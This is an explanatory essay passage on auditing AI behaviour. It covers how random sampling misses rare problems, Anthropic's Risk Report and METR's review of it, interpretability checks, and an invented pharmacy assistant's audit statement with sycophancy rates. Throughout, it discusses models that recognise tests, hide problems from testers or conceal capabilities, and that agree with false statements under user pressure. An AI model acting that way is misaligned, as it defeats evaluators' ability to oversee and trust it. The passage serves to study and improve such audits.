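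Random sampling finds common problems much more easily than rare ones. A problem that appears in one context in 20 has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 60 random contexts, unless the model hides it from testers. For a problem that appears in one context in a million, the same chance requires about three million random contexts. The *Risk Report* lists both weaknesses of sampling among its own limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and some context-dependent problems may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

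Anthropic gives four arguments against pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the arguments like this is legitimate if they fail independently. But if a model recognises tests, its alignment test results are weaker evidence, and if earlier models also recognised tests, experience with them is weaker evidence too.

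Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the *Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the *Risk Report* "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

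The reliance on capabilities makes sense in terms of reaction norms. If a model can't carry out a complicated attack, its norm for succeeding at one is zero in every context, including those nobody has tested. Evidence of inability therefore supports a claim about a whole class of contexts, which evidence of good behaviour in a sample cannot do. But testers have to make sure the model isn't concealing what it can do, better tools can raise its abilities without any change to the weights, and the argument doesn't carry over to more capable models.

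METR's review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the *Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples missing from the public version of the report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

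### Evidence from inside the network

Where auditors can't sample the contexts, they can try to learn how the network would compute its behaviour there. This is most immediately useful for detecting states that a model doesn't write down. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete check. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten work could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Tools that read internal activity might still reveal the recognition, as they did in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2.

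Researchers could also suppress the internal pattern that represents being tested and see whether behaviour changes, much as the experiments on agreeableness and neuroticism added and subtracted single features. This would be better evidence of cause than a judge's reading of a transcript. But the experiment would measure the reaction norm of an altered model, and the alteration may affect more than whether the model recognises tests.

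A third option is to choose what to test using internal activity. If contexts that the network processes similarly also produce similar behaviour, an auditor could group a large collection of contexts by internal activity and sample from every group, including those that are rare in use. The finding that internal activity on such prompts changed together under fine-tuning gives the idea some support, but does not show the same for behaviour.

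None of these methods yet supports a claim about every context. An auditor can measure a detector's accuracy only on cases where the answer is already known, and those cases are another finite sample of contexts. The detector may still miss kinds of deception that the sample doesn't include.

A mathematical proof can in principle do better than sampling by covering a whole class of contexts. Bhargava and colleagues proved a bound on what a single self-attention head can output when someone controls part of its input. The bound depends on the singular values of the head's weight matrices, which measure how far each matrix can stretch a vector. No permitted input can produce an output that violates the bound, and an auditor can check this from the weights without sampling prompts. However, the theorem covers only one head, while a model combines many heads with other operations over dozens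 of layers. The theorem also concerns vectors, and nobody can yet translate "agrees with a false statement" into a condition on vectors that holds in every context.

### A worked audit statement

Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She also observes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A standard form for such claims would make clear which contexts a result covers, though it wouldn't supply the missing methods.

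Brennan and Cheong (2026) propose several useful elements of an audit in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*. Their test puts 15 prompts to an agent in six settings, such as emotional support and ethical judgement. They want each scenario in which a user applies pressure to be paired with a version without pressure, because sycophancy is a change in behaviour and measuring it requires a baseline. They score what the agent recommends separately from how it sounds, and repeat the test later in a conversation and after each update.

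Fifteen prompts are enough to compare agents in matched situations, but far too few for a claim about rare behaviour. Even if they were a random sample of use, 15 passes would leave an upper bound of 18 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 20, because it is slightly too high for small samples.)

The following statement is for an invented assistant that answers a pharmacy's customers. The auditor drew 3,000 contexts at random from a month of real conversations, kept the three kinds of context in the same proportions as in use, and took one reply for each context.

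| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | one fixed version of the weights, the pharmacy's own system prompt, temperature 1 |
| Trait | the reply agrees with a false statement about a medicine; two pharmacists marked every reply |
| Contexts | conversations in English of up to ten turns, text only, no stored memory |
| Weighting | 60% of customers ask if the statement is true, 30% say they believe it, 10% reject a correction |
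| Result by context | asks: 4 of 1,800 (0.2%); believes: 14 of 900 (1.6%); rejects a correction: 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Average | 42 of 3,000, or 1.4% (95% interval 1.0 to 1.8%) |
| Rare behaviour | no reply recommended a dangerous dose; upper bound 0.1% for this mix of contexts |
| Variation | the average ran from 0.9 to 2.6% under four rewordings of the system prompt |
| Signs of test recognition | the model mentioned a possible test in 150 contexts; leaving them out changed the average by less than 0.1 points |
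| Untested | other languages, images, longer conversations, customers trying to mislead the model |

Readers can reweight the results for a different mix of contexts. If 60 per cent of customers on a complaints line reject a correction, 30 per cent state a belief and 10 per cent simply ask, the expected failure rate is about 5.3 per cent. The statement doesn't include a claim that the model never agrees with a falsehood, which the 24 failures in the last group would refute. The line on test recognition covers only what the model wrote, so the model may have recognised a test without mentioning it.

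The untested region needs a number as well as a description. If a share u of real use falls outside the tested contexts and the average inside them is a, the overall rate lies between

(1 − u) · a and (1 − u) · a + u

Suppose 5 per cent of the pharmacy's customers write in languages other than English. The overall rate of agreement with false statements could then be from 1.3 to 6.3 per cent, and the upper bound for dangerous doses rises from 0.1 to about 5.1 per cent. Almost all of that 5.1 per cent comes from the customers the audit left out, so the next 300 contexts would be better drawn from them than from more English conversations.
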